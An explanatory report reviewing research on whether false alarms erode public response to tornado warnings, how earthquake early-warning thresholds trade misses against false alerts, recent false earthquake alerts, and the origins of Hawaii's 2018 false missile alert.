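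Simmons and Sutter acknowledge that casualty records cannot show whether anyone ignored a warning. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examined how false alarms and misses affect trust, and how trust affects people's responses to warnings. The 2013 conference version used a September 2012 internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions, matched against the official record of warnings. People who thought their warning system was inaccurate, because of either false alarms or misses, tended to trust the Weather Service less. Those who trusted it less were less likely to choose a protective action in response to a hypothetical warning. People's views of the system's accuracy depended partly on how accurate warnings had been where they lived, and partly on their knowledge and background.

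The survey measured trust, perceived accuracy and intended response at the same time, so it cannot show which came first. For example, someone who already distrusts the government's forecasters may remember more of their mistakes. People may also not respond as they said they would, since choosing an action in a questionnaire is much easier than getting children into a basement at night.

Trainor and colleagues came closer to observing behaviour. Interviewers telephoned households within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning in their county, completing 804 interviews after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. They asked whether people had taken protective action and, if so, what they had done. The researchers then matched each answer to the county's official false alarm ratio over the previous three years.

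People were less likely to act in counties with higher false alarm ratios. Each additional percentage point lowered the log odds of taking any action by 0.020 (p = 0.003), which reduces the odds (the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting) by about 2%. If 70% of people act in one county, the estimate predicts that about 66% would act in a county whose ratio is ten points higher. The decline was steeper for sheltering, with a coefficient of −0.049 relative to doing nothing, compared with −0.027 for looking for information or protecting property. A ratio ten points higher would reduce the odds of sheltering, relative to doing nothing, by about 39%.

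People did not seem to know their county's false alarm ratio, even though it predicted their behaviour. Asked how frequent false alarms were in their area on a scale of one to ten, 65% answered one or two, although more than half of the warnings were false in most of the areas. The county's ratio did not predict people's answers once other factors were in the model (coefficient 0.006, p = 0.416), and their answers did not predict whether they took protective action (0.165, p = 0.441). People who trusted local weather providers more tended to give lower estimates. Trainor and colleagues described their finding as the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behaviour, and urged significant caution in interpreting it.

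### Evidence against an effect

The main evidence on the other side comes from the south-eastern United States, where most American tornado deaths occur. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto ran four online surveys in the summer of 2016 of about 4,000 residents of 12 states, roughly a quarter of them in mobile homes. They asked about false alarms and what people had done after a watch or warning for a past tornado. They then checked the previous five years of warnings for each person's county.

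On average, respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 39 on a scale from 0 to 100. The official false alarm ratio in their counties averaged about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the period had been a false alarm. The correlation between respondents' ratings and the official ratios was practically zero, at 0.013 in one pair of surveys and 0.009 in the other.

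The actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people reported taking action, and neither did the number of warnings. This is evidence against both warning fatigue and the cry-wolf effect. Perceptions did predict action. Unexpectedly, the odds of having acted were about 0.8% higher for each extra point of perceived false alarms. They were also 1.4% to 1.7% higher for each extra point of perceived accuracy. The two perceptions were almost unrelated to each other, though they might seem like opposites.

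False alarms do not necessarily encourage people to shelter. People who take warnings seriously may notice more of them, including more false alarms. Someone who spent an hour sheltering also has more reason to remember that no tornado came than someone who ignored the warning.

Respondents gave mixed accounts of how false alarms affect them. In response to separate statements, 58% agreed that false alarms made them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, 44% that they became more critical of later warnings, and 55% that they would look for more information before deciding what to do. They reported much more relief and gratitude when nothing happened than they did under a warning, and no more anger. But among those who had not acted, 868 said a previous experience had indicated they were not in danger, while 459 said they did not believe the alert was accurate. Some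 of those previous experiences may have been false alarms.

Earlier research is also divided. Trainor and colleagues cite studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no cry-wolf effect, and Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) in which lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly change how people responded to winter weather warnings. Lindell and colleagues (2016) found that people with more experience of false alarms were slightly less likely to expect to shelter immediately, but the link was not statistically significant. But Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, the reverse of what Lim and colleagues found. Paul and colleagues (2015) concluded that frequent false alarms may have affected how people in Joplin responded in 2011.

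### Close calls and what people mean by a false alarm

The official ratio differs from the public's estimate partly because the Weather Service and the public define "false alarm" differently. The Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm unless a confirmed tornado touches down inside the warned area while the warning is in force. A warning is therefore a false alarm if the tornado touches down a mile outside the boundary or five minutes after the warning expires, or if a funnel cloud never reaches the ground.

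Trainor and colleagues asked people to describe a false alarm in their own words and sorted the answers.

| What people took a false alarm to be | Share |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted | 41.1% |
| A warning without good cause, such as a mistaken sighting or a lie | 35.2% |
| Did not know | 8.5% |
| A siren test or a malfunction | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6.1% |
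| There is no such thing | 2.3% |

More than a third of people reserve the term "false alarm" for warnings that nobody should have issued. They could truthfully say their area has "very few" false alarms even where most warnings are false by the official definition. However, in simple correlations, people who thought of false alarms as unjustified saw more of them, while in the regression they saw fewer. Trainor and colleagues could not explain the reversal.

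Barnes and colleagues, in *False alarms and close calls*, proposed replacing the sharp line between hit and false alarm with a continuum that includes close calls, in which the event nearly happens or happens just outside the warning's limits. A family who hear that a tornado flattened a barn in the next valley may believe the warning, even if the official record counts it as false. A correct warning can also seem false to people under it, most of whom see no tornado because the warning covers far more homes than the tornado hits. Donner and colleagues (2012) found that residents in the South also counted watches, which announce only that tornadoes are possible, as false alarms when no tornado clearly appeared.

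Two counties with the same official false alarm ratio may therefore have had very different experiences, with repeated near misses in one and clear weather in the other. If near misses keep people alert, the official ratio is a poor measure of the false alarms that might lead people to ignore warnings, and a study that relies on it could miss a real effect. A warning that states the chance of a tornado, like those tested in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, would at least make it clear that a tornado might not occur.

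Lim and colleagues treat the average answer of 39 as a perceived false alarm ratio of 39%, but they had asked how frequent false alarms were, on a scale from "never" to "certainly". The average respondent's county had about 12.6 warnings in five years, or two and a half a year, and about two of those were false. Many households would have been under fewer, since each warning covers only part of a county. Someone who gets one false alarm a year might reasonably call them infrequent, even if that person has never had a true one. So the survey shows that people do not think of false alarms as common, but it is weaker evidence that they would misjudge the share of warnings that prove false.

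### Why the studies disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies, because their confidence intervals barely overlap. I compared the odds of acting in a county where all warnings are false with the odds in a county where none are. For the first pair of surveys by Lim and colleagues, a rough interval calculated from the published odds ratio and p-value runs from a quarter lower to four times higher. For the other pair, it runs from about half to 3.4 times the odds where none are false. The coefficient from Trainor and colleagues implies that the odds are about 86% lower, and nearly half lower even at the weak end of its interval.

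The positive finding is weaker than its sample size of 804 suggests. Everyone in a county has the same false alarm ratio, so the ratio took at most 17 values. People in the same county also experienced the same storm, sirens and television forecasters, and the analysis describes no adjustment for this. Treating neighbours as independent observations overstates the certainty of a result.

The storms also differed greatly. The interviews in Riley County, Kansas, followed an EF4 tornado, those in Tulsa and Denver followed false alarms, and those in the Bronx followed a tornado that struck without a warning. A person's decision to shelter must depend a great deal on how threatening the sky looks, but the regression included no measure of the storm's strength. If the counties with high false alarm ratios happened to have milder events, people there would have sheltered less for reasons unrelated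 to earlier false alarms. With only 17 events, that coincidence is plausible.

Lim and colleagues studied many more counties and controlled for state, which removes broad regional differences. But people were recalling a past tornado, possibly from years before, and the county's false alarm ratio may not reflect the warnings they had experienced by then. The ratios were also clustered near the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of about 15 points, and part of that spread was random. If every warning had the same 87% chance of being false, the ratios of counties with 12 or 13 warnings each would still differ by about nine points. If people respond to their area's longer history, a noisy five-year ratio would make a real effect look smaller. But noise would not normally turn a large negative effect into a slightly positive one, so it only partly explains the conflict.

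Regional differences are a bigger concern for the casualty study. Where radar covers the lower part of a storm poorly, forecasters miss more tornadoes and raise more false alarms. The South-east has many mobile homes, which give little protection, and frequent weak, short-lived tornadoes that are hard to forecast. An area can therefore have both a high false alarm ratio and a high death toll without one causing the other. A regression can control for such differences only to the extent that its variables measure them. Unexplained variation between forecast offices could also contribute to the link between false alarms and casualties, since an office that is good at telling true threats from false ones may also be good at getting people to listen.

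A death toll, however, has advantages over any survey. It does not depend on memory or on how people want an interviewer to see them. Respondents who know they ought to shelter may say that they did, and if most do so everywhere, the survey could miss a real difference between counties. False alarms could also delay people by a few vital minutes without changing whether they report having "taken action". Studies of drivers have found such delays, which a yes-or-no survey question would miss.

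The studies also cover different periods. Simmons and Sutter's data end in 2004, when each warning covered a whole county and most people got it from a siren, radio or television. Trainor and colleagues finished interviewing in 2010, before emergency alerts on mobile phones and social media became widespread, as Lim and colleagues point out. By 2016 a resident could check a radar map on a phone within seconds of a warning. In the laboratory, the cry-wolf effect nearly vanished once people could check an alarm easily, so it may have weakened among the public too. No study has tested this by asking the same questions before and after these tools became common.

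### Can a ratio that people don't notice change what they do?

Both surveys that compared perceptions with the record found that people did not know their county's false alarm ratio. This fits Lim and colleagues' null result, since people do not react to something they have not noticed, but Trainor and colleagues' finding still needs an explanation.

People may learn from false alarms without keeping count. Someone who has sheltered four times for nothing may be slower to take shelter the fifth time but be unable to say how many warnings were false. The students who matched their responses to the reliability of an alarm had far more practice, but they too were adjusting a habit. Trainor and colleagues similarly suggest that how often false alarms actually occur may influence behaviour even when people misjudge it.

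False alarms could also affect residents indirectly, through broadcasters and emergency managers. The Weather Service does not tell the public afterwards whether a warning was false, and it does not publicise the yearly false alarm ratio. Broadcasters and emergency managers, however, handle many more warnings than any household, so they have a better idea of how often no tornado follows. In a county with many false alarms, a presenter might sound less urgent or an official might wait before sounding the sirens. Residents would then respond less because the message was weaker, whatever they thought about false alarms. Nobody has tested this explanation against the county data.

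The third route is through trust, and it has the most evidence. Ripberger and colleagues found that people's experience of errors affected how accurate they thought the system was, which affected their trust in it, which affected what they said they would do. Each link is partial, so the effect of errors on what people say they would do should be small. Data from Trainor and colleagues are only weakly consistent with this route. Trust was slightly lower in counties with higher false alarm ratios, but it fell just short of statistical significance as a predictor of action (p = 0.066), and the county ratio still predicted action when trust was in the model.

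The remaining explanation is that the false alarm ratio has no effect itself but is correlated with some other feature of the county that does. The evidence cannot rule this out, and the small number of counties makes it more plausible.

### How large would the effect have to be?

Even if false alarms reduce response as much as Trainor and colleagues estimated, that might not justify the stricter warning threshold adopted in 2012. Suppose 100 households are each in the path of a different tornado, and 70% of those warned before touchdown protect themselves. At the detection rate of 2008 to 2011, 66 households would be warned in time and 46 would protect themselves. At the rate of 2012 to 2016, only 53 would be warned in time, and 37 would protect themselves if the response rate stayed at 70%. If the false alarm ratio were six points lower, the estimate implies that the response rate would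 rise to about 72%, so 38 would protect themselves. The higher response rate would therefore add only about one household, while the drop in timely warnings would subtract nine.

The calculation exaggerates the harm, because most of the tornadoes that lost their warnings were weak and unlikely to kill anyone. It also leaves out the time people save by sheltering for fewer false alarms. The cry-wolf effect on sheltering alone was also more than twice as strong as the effect on action of any kind. But fewer, more accurate warnings would get more people to safety only if the cry-wolf effect were considerably larger than the central estimate.

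The shift could have served as a test, because false alarms fell nationwide within about a year while forecasters' skill stayed about the same. But the test would have required a record of how people responded to warnings before and after 2012, and Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service has no data on public response. Officials told them that the agency lacked the staff and resources to measure the direct effect of its messages. The Service was preparing a survey, but it was for "core partners", mostly emergency managers and other officials, and could not show whether residents took shelter.

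## How many false earthquake warnings will people accept?

Earthquake warnings give people seconds to respond, compared with minutes for tornado warnings, but the response takes much less effort. The standard US advice is to drop to the floor, take cover under something solid and hold on. Surveys suggest that the public would tolerate many false alarms in exchange for those seconds, and some residents want alerts even for shaking too weak to break anything. Almost all of this evidence is self-reported rather than based on observed behavior.

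### From the first wave to the phone

An earthquake sends out fast waves that are usually weak, followed by slower waves that do most of the damage. A warning system detects the fast waves at seismometers near the source and uses those first readings to estimate the earthquake's location and size, and how strongly the ground will shake at each distance. It then alerts the places where the estimated shaking exceeds a set level. The alert travels over phone and broadcast networks, so it can arrive before the slower waves. Japan has run a public system of this kind since 2007. It sends alerts to phones, television stations and loudspeakers, and trains can take precautions too, as AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026) explains.

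Magnitude measures the size of an earthquake at its source, and intensity measures how strongly the ground shakes at a particular place. Japan's weather agency warns the public when it expects an intensity of "lower 5" or more, on a scale that ends at 7, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026). The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert for the West Coast. If the estimated magnitude is at least 5, ShakeAlert sends emergency messages to phones wherever it predicts light shaking, which is intensity 4 on the Modified Mercalli scale used by American seismologists.

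On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. No such earthquake had happened, but a real one would have given people the same notice. According to USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025), the slower waves would have reached Carson City, 23 km from the reported source, about seven seconds after the message went out, Reno (41 km) after 12 seconds and South Lake Tahoe (52 km) after 15. If the computers had waited five more seconds for better data, Carson City would have had two seconds' notice.

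Waiting improves the estimate, sometimes within seconds. On 24 August 2026 a private laboratory in Chengdu, the Institute of Care-life, issued an alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Sichuan, five seconds after the ground began to move. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) gives the laboratory's later estimates as 6.4 at the sixth second, 3.7 at the seventh and 3.9 by the seventeenth. The national network's final figure was 4.7. Waiting two more seconds would have removed most of the error, but the slower waves would have travelled about 7 km farther before the alert went out.

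Early magnitude estimates tend to be too low for the largest earthquakes, because the fault is still breaking when the alert goes out. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye through a commonly used warning program. For the magnitude 7.8 earthquake, the program could alert within four seconds but estimated a magnitude of only about 7, because it uses just the first four seconds of the fast waves. Another method, which uses data up to the time the slower waves should arrive, had estimated 7.5. In the replays, an alert threshold of intensity 3 or 4 provided up to 20 or 30 seconds' notice in areas where shaking later reached intensity 6 to 8. Waiting until severe shaking was certain would have used up much of that time.

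Earthquake alerts also go out automatically, with no time for anyone to catch mistakes, whereas forecasters can discuss a tornado warning before issuing it.

### Wrong alerts from a perfect estimate

Better seismometers and faster computers would not remove the errors. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, imagined a system that knows an earthquake's final size and position the moment it begins. It would still have to forecast the shaking at each place, and the standard equations give only the median. Actual shaking varies around that median with a standard deviation of about a factor of two. If the forecast is 20% of g (the acceleration of gravity), the true figure will be below 10% or above 40% about a third of the time.

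To see how often this leads to a wrong alert, the researchers simulated 480,000 years of Californian earthquakes, about 40 million, as experienced in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield. They added 10 million earthquakes placed at random. For each earthquake, they compared the median forecast with a randomly drawn "actual" level of shaking, and counted an alert as false if the actual shaking was below the level at which the user suffers damage. The five sets gave similar results.

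Misses were far more common than false alarms. For a user who suffers damage at 20% of g (roughly "very strong" shaking) and gets an alert whenever the forecast reaches that level, 63% of cases in the random set were misses, 25% were hits and about 12% were false alarms. These figures exclude the many earthquakes that needed no alert and got none. The perfect system caught only 28% of the damaging earthquakes.

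This is because small earthquakes are so common. For each step down in magnitude there are about ten times as many earthquakes, but the shaking at a given distance only halves. If ten earthquakes are just large enough for the forecast shaking to equal the damage level, the actual shaking will exceed that level in about five of them. There will also be about 100 earthquakes one magnitude smaller, with forecasts of half the damage level, and each has a 16% chance of exceeding it. So about 16 damaging earthquakes will occur without an alert and about five with one.

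### Who should want a low threshold?

The remedy that Minson and colleagues propose is to alert well below the damage level. They measured the benefit as the share of preventable loss that the warnings save, after paying for every response, including the needless ones. In terms of the probability of detection and the false alarm ratio, their formula comes to:

share of loss saved = probability of detection × [1 − 1 ÷ (r × (1 − false alarm ratio))]

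Here r is the cost of the damage divided by the cost of the action that prevents it. The table uses their results for damage at 20% of g. They report the savings of 28% and 80%. The other savings and the detection figure in the last row are approximate values calculated from the formula.

| Alert if the chance of damaging shaking is at least | Forecast shaking at that point | Damaging earthquakes caught | False alarm ratio | Loss saved, r = 100 | Loss saved, r = 5 |
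|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48.6% of g | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% of g | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 8.2% of g | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 5% | 6.4% of g | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

For a user who would lose 100 times as much from damage as from responding, the best of the four thresholds is the one that makes 79% of alerts false. This ratio is meant to represent someone who loses little more than a few seconds by getting under a desk to avoid a falling bookcase. Under the cost-loss rule, that person should act whenever the chance of damage exceeds 1%, which corresponds to forecast shaking of about 4% of g, a fifth of the damage level.

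The last column applies to a printer whose presses jam in strong shaking. A jam costs $1,000 and an orderly shutdown costs $200 in lost work, so the printer should shut down only when the chance of damage is above 20%. Even perfect warnings could save no more than 80% of the loss, because the shutdown costs $200 every time. At the lowest threshold in the table, needless shutdowns cancel nearly all the benefit. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear power station costs more than $250 million, and Minson and colleagues doubt that earthquake warnings are a good tool for such stations.

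One alert threshold therefore cannot suit everyone, and a public service has to choose a compromise or let users set their own. The calculation leaves out any cry-wolf effect, which would reduce the gains from the lowest thresholds.

Residents would experience a false alarm ratio of 79% quite differently from the similar ratio for tornado warnings, because these false alarms are real earthquakes that shook the ground less than 20% of g. When the forecast is 6.4% of g, there is about a 95% chance that the shaking reaches at least 2% of g, which people feel as light shaking. Most people who received such an alert would feel the earthquake seconds later, and many would probably consider the alert correct, whereas most people under a false tornado warning see nothing.

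Real systems do worse than the imaginary one. For a magnitude 6 earthquake 20 km away, an error of half a magnitude either way can put the forecast shaking anywhere from under 4% of g to over 10%. In the Turkish replays, the program also put an earthquake in the wrong place at first, an error left out of any analysis that assumes perfect knowledge of the source. These errors add a more obvious kind of false alarm, in which nobody feels anything.

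### What people on the US West Coast said

In 2019 Minson and colleagues found no robust research on what the public wanted from an earthquake early warning system. *Great expectations for earthquake early warnings on the United States West Coast* (Bostrom, McBride and colleagues, 2022) partly filled that gap with a February 2021 survey of representative samples of 1,219 adults in California, 1,020 in Oregon and 1,037 in Washington. Respondents had high expectations of ShakeAlert, and most said they would tolerate both missed and mistaken alerts, though they wanted a quick explanation afterwards. Some wanted alerts at lower thresholds than officials and scientists had proposed, in a few cases for any shaking they might feel.

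Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the operators consider offering such alerts to people who opt in, for instance through a phone app, at least while alerts are still rare. They expect people to want low thresholds less as they gain experience, as in Japan and New Zealand. The tolerance for errors that respondents reported may change with experience too, since most were saying how they would feel about errors in a service they had never used. When the survey took place, phone alerts were available statewide only in California, where they had been running for about 18 months, and awareness there was only slightly higher than in the other two states.

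People who were tolerant of errors also tended to find the system more useful. This might be because people forgive errors in a service they value, or just as easily because optimistic people answer both questions favorably. A single survey is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Respondents to the same survey also reported what they did in their most recent earthquake, and their answers are less encouraging. Of those who felt strong or violent shaking, 13% dropped, took cover and held on, as advised. A quarter stood in a doorway, 12% left the building at once, and 27% stopped what they were doing and stayed put. Of those who felt weaker shaking, only 7% followed the advice and 53% stayed put.

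Most of these people presumably had no warning, and a phone alert that tells them what to do might work better. But only people who act get the benefit that Minson and colleagues calculate. If no more than 13% of people took cover, the 80% saving in the table would shrink to about 10% across the population. In that case, getting people to practise would do more good than any change to the threshold. Many unnecessary alerts might even help, since people could treat them as drills.

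### False alerts from faults in the system

The worst false earthquake alerts of recent years came from faulty data or software. The alert threshold made little difference, because the systems reported earthquakes large enough to pass any threshold in use.

USGS confirmed that its December 2025 alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada was false and that no earthquake had happened. The alert reached phones at 8:06 in the morning, some of them nearly 200 miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area (Fang 2025, *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*). Even a real earthquake of that size would have caused only weak shaking in Sacramento, which is closer. The agency cancelled the alert several minutes later. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of a communications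 fault between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had broken, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. ShakeAlert's safeguards against such signals were not enough. USGS says it is improving them while keeping the requirement for extremely fast alerts, but the two aims conflict because checking a reading against more stations takes time.

A much larger error followed in Japan on 16 October 2026. At 12:40 pm the Japan Meteorological Agency warned of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake and the highest possible intensity for an area from Hokkaido to central Japan. The largest earthquake ever measured was magnitude 9.5, in Chile in 1960. The actual earthquake that day was a magnitude 6.9 near Kamchatka, in Russia, and the strongest shaking in Japan was intensity 1. The agency cancelled the warning after eight minutes and apologised.

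The agency later found two programming errors. The system first placed the source too far away, outside the region it covers, and calculated the magnitude from that location. Seismic waves weaken with distance, so the same reading implies a far larger earthquake if the source is farther away. The system then moved the source back inside the region, to the northern Kuril Islands, but kept the magnitude of 9.9 when it forecast the shaking. The second error involved a rule the agency had added after a false warning in 2020, which followed an earthquake near the island of Torishima. The rule told the system to ignore stations more than 700 km from the source. Jiji Press's *Programming Errors behind False Oct. Quake Warning in Japan* (2026) reports that a system update in 2022 dropped this rule, and apparently nobody noticed for four years.

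In an earlier case, in August 2009, abnormal data from one station in Chiba set off a warning for the Tokyo region. According to NOWnews' *日本全國嚇破膽！氣象廳誤發「規模9.9」地震速報 8分鐘後急撤回*, a Taiwanese report, the cause was a flawed software change made the day before. In both 2009 and 2026, the fault was introduced during maintenance of a working system. More thorough testing of updates would prevent such false alarms without reducing warning time.

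The Sichuan alert raises a different problem, because it went out under another organisation's name. The China Earthquake Administration says that the laboratory had no right to issue its own estimates, that the provincial authority had ended the laboratory's agreement a month earlier, and that the laboratory labelled the false alert as coming from the official national network. Global Times' *China earthquake authority says institute violated rules over false magnitude-7.7 alert* adds that the official network had sent its own alerts to more than 10 million users six seconds after the earthquake began. People who received the false alert would naturally blame the official network.

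### How people reacted

Ridgecrest, California, received the first false ShakeAlert message in May 2020, ten months after a series of significant earthquakes there. *CEHC Professor Examines Earthquake Post-Alert Messaging Following False Alarm* (Nolan, 2023) describes a study of the false alert's effects by Jeanette Sutton, who researches disaster communication at the University at Albany. Her team interviewed 40 people in Ridgecrest, then held focus groups elsewhere in Southern California with people who had not received the alert.

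Many of the Ridgecrest residents had sheltered for a long time. The follow-up message came soon, unlike the correction of Hawaii's missile alert, but it confused people. It said the alert was "cancelled" and "requires investigation", and people did not understand what there was to investigate or whether they were safe. Most also disliked a line congratulating those who had protected themselves. They wanted a plain statement about their safety, such as "no further action is required", though one participant recognised that nobody can promise that no earthquake is about to happen. Sutton recommends that a correction address safety first, then the organisation's reputation and public education.

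The Israeli false alert of 26 October 2024 comes closest to a natural experiment. The country's system classified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. It was Israel's first public earthquake alert, and it came after a year of almost daily missile alerts. If warning fatigue carries over from one hazard to another, it should have been strong there. In *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026) report a preregistered survey of 1,043 people, conducted shortly afterwards. Because the alert covered only part of the country, they could compare people who received it with people who did not.

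The public remained largely motivated to follow earthquake alerts, showed considerable tolerance of false ones and still wanted warnings of shaking that could be felt but would do no damage. But people were significantly less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. The comparison between areas is a strength because it does not depend on people remembering how they had felt before. However, the outcomes are attitudes, so they don't show whether the false alert changed behavior. That would require recording who takes cover at the next alert.

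In Japan the false warning disrupted transport more than anything else. Safety systems cut the power on part of the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line out of Tokyo, and trains did not run there again until about one o'clock, NOWnews reported. Some phones sounded again for the cancellation and frightened people a second time. Other people suspected a fault at once because the magnitude was so implausible. The mobile operator NTT Docomo had a separate failure and could not deliver the emergency message to its customers, according to *震度７の緊急地震速報取り消し*, a Japanese-language report from that day. In a real earthquake, customers relying on that message would have missed the warning.

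The reaction to a false alert in Cuba was more disruptive. The alert reached Android phones in several provinces on 18 August 2026, and many people left their homes and workplaces (Marquez, 2026, *False Earthquake Alert Sparks Panic Across Cuba*). Leaving a building takes longer than getting under a table, and in a real earthquake it can put people in the way of falling masonry.

### Google's alerts on Android phones

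Cuba's alert came through a system that Google began offering in 2021. By 2025 it covered 98 countries, many of them without a seismic network good enough for warnings. When the motion sensors in many Android phones in one area detect shaking at about the same time, Google's servers estimate the earthquake's location and size and alert phones further away. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years.

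By March 2024 it had issued alerts for 1,279 events, and only three of these were false, according to Live Science. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once caused the third. The false alarm ratio is therefore about 0.2%, but this counts an alert as false only if there was no earthquake. Of the people who received an alert and gave feedback, 85% said they had felt shaking, so up to 15% had not. The National Weather Service's definition of a false tornado warning also differs from the public's, but in the opposite direction.

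The feedback was still very favourable. Google Research's *Android Earthquake Alerts* reports that 85% of more than 1.5 million responses rated the alert "very helpful", as did 79% of responses from people who had felt no shaking. (The 85% is separate from the share who felt shaking.) Scimex's *Android's quake detection provides early warning for a third of users* adds that 84% said they would trust the system more next time. Despite the large number of responses, these results are hard to interpret because Google ran the survey on its own product and people chose whether to respond. People annoyed by the alert may have dismissed it or switched alerts off instead of answering.

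Timeliness was a bigger weakness than false alarms. Only 36% of respondents got the alert before they felt shaking, while 28% got it during the shaking and 23% afterwards. The most serious known error came in February 2023, when the system greatly underestimated the size of the Turkish earthquakes. Google's researchers later reran the data with improved methods and found that the strongest type of alert, which tells people to act at once, would have reached as many as ten million devices, according to TechSpot.

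The system did better in the magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara in April 2025. Stogaitis and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, report that it detected the earthquake in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. Those users had a median of 56 seconds before weak shaking reached them, although people near the source had less. Stogaitis and colleagues put the system's precision at 99%, or a false alarm ratio of 1%. These are again Google's own figures. Harold Tobin, a seismologist at the University of Washington, told *Nature* that Google has a responsibility to be very transparent about how the system works, so that civil authorities can judge it for themselves.

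### Why tolerance may be higher than for tornadoes

People need only a few seconds to take cover from an earthquake, while a family in a tornado shelter may lose half an hour. People also learn very soon whether an earthquake alert was right, because they can feel whether the ground shakes. Students in the chemical plant experiments almost stopped ignoring unreliable alarms once they could check them, and checking an earthquake alert takes almost no effort. The benefit of taking cover is also easy to picture for anybody who has seen a bookcase fall.

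Each of these reasons has exceptions in real cases. Responding took more time or effort in Ridgecrest, where people stayed under cover for a long time, and in Cuba, where they left buildings. In Japan, stopped trains inconvenienced thousands of people who had no say in the matter. The lack of shaking after the Ridgecrest alert did not reassure people who had recently lived through a series of real earthquakes and thought another might be coming. A prompt, clear cancellation helps somewhat by telling people when they can stop responding.

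The Israeli result also fits poorly with the idea that people tolerate false alarms mainly because responding takes little effort. Reaching a shelter generally takes more effort than dropping to the floor, yet people were more forgiving of false missile alerts than of false earthquake alerts. After a year of war, Israelis had good reason to take missiles seriously, while few had felt a damaging earthquake. Tolerance may depend more on how threatening people find the hazard than on how much effort the response takes. If so, the high tolerance on the US West Coast may partly reflect how many residents there expect a damaging earthquake in their lifetime, and it may not carry over to places where earthquakes are rare.

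People have also received few false earthquake warnings so far. A Californian may have received one or two in several years, and someone in an area affected by the Android errors perhaps one. Nobody has yet experienced the low alert thresholds that Minson and colleagues recommend for people who can take protective action with little disruption. At those thresholds, roughly four in five alerts would precede shaking too weak to do harm. The USGS questionnaire *Did You Feel It?* already collects public reports of shaking, and researchers are extending it to ask how people reacted to an alert. The answers would still be self-reports, but they would describe an alert people had just received. Comparing places with and without an earlier false alarm could show whether people are less likely to take cover after a false alarm.

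## What did the false missile alert in Hawaii do to trust?

Hawaii's false missile alert began with a drill, whereas the false earthquake alerts in Nevada and Japan began with faulty signals or code. At 8:07 on Saturday 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across the state carried the words "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." No missile was coming, but the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

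People in Hawaii had some reason to believe the alert. North Korea had been testing missiles, and six weeks earlier a New York Times article had cited security experts who put the chance of war between 15% and 50%.

### How a drill reached the public

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, which sends the state's alerts, had run missile attack drills in which an officer phoned the warning centre pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real launch, and staff worked through a checklist. Bruce Oliveira, a retired general who investigated for the state, reported in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (2018) that staff only pretended to sound the sirens, call the counties and close the steel doors. The only step they actually carried out was activating the alert system. They logged in to the live software and picked a test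 message, which was meant to stay off the public's phones, from a menu that also held the real alert. They had done this 26 times without a mishap.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and mobile networks, ran its own investigation, and Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, presented the first findings. The midnight shift had already run one drill that night. Its supervisor decided to run another, unannounced, as the day shift took over at 8:00, because responding would be difficult during a change of shift. He mentioned this to the day supervisor, who thought the drill was for the outgoing staff and so was not in the room to oversee it.

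At 8:05 the night supervisor made the call and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", as scripted, but the middle came from the text of a real alert and included "this is not a drill". Three officers heard it on a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". He chose the live message, then clicked yes on a prompt to confirm that he wanted to send "this Alert". The prompt was the same for tests. The other officers had understood that it was an exercise.

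The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so in January Wiley could not say whether the officer had believed the missile was real or had picked the wrong line of the menu. By April the FCC had decided that he believed it was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018). Oliveira recommended a more specific confirmation question, asking whether the user wants to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". That would stop someone who had clicked on the wrong line, but not an officer who thinks a missile is on its way. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, the FCC's testimony to a Senate committee, pointed out that the officer was the only person who thought the event was real, so a rule requiring a second officer's approval, which the state did not have, would have prevented the alert.

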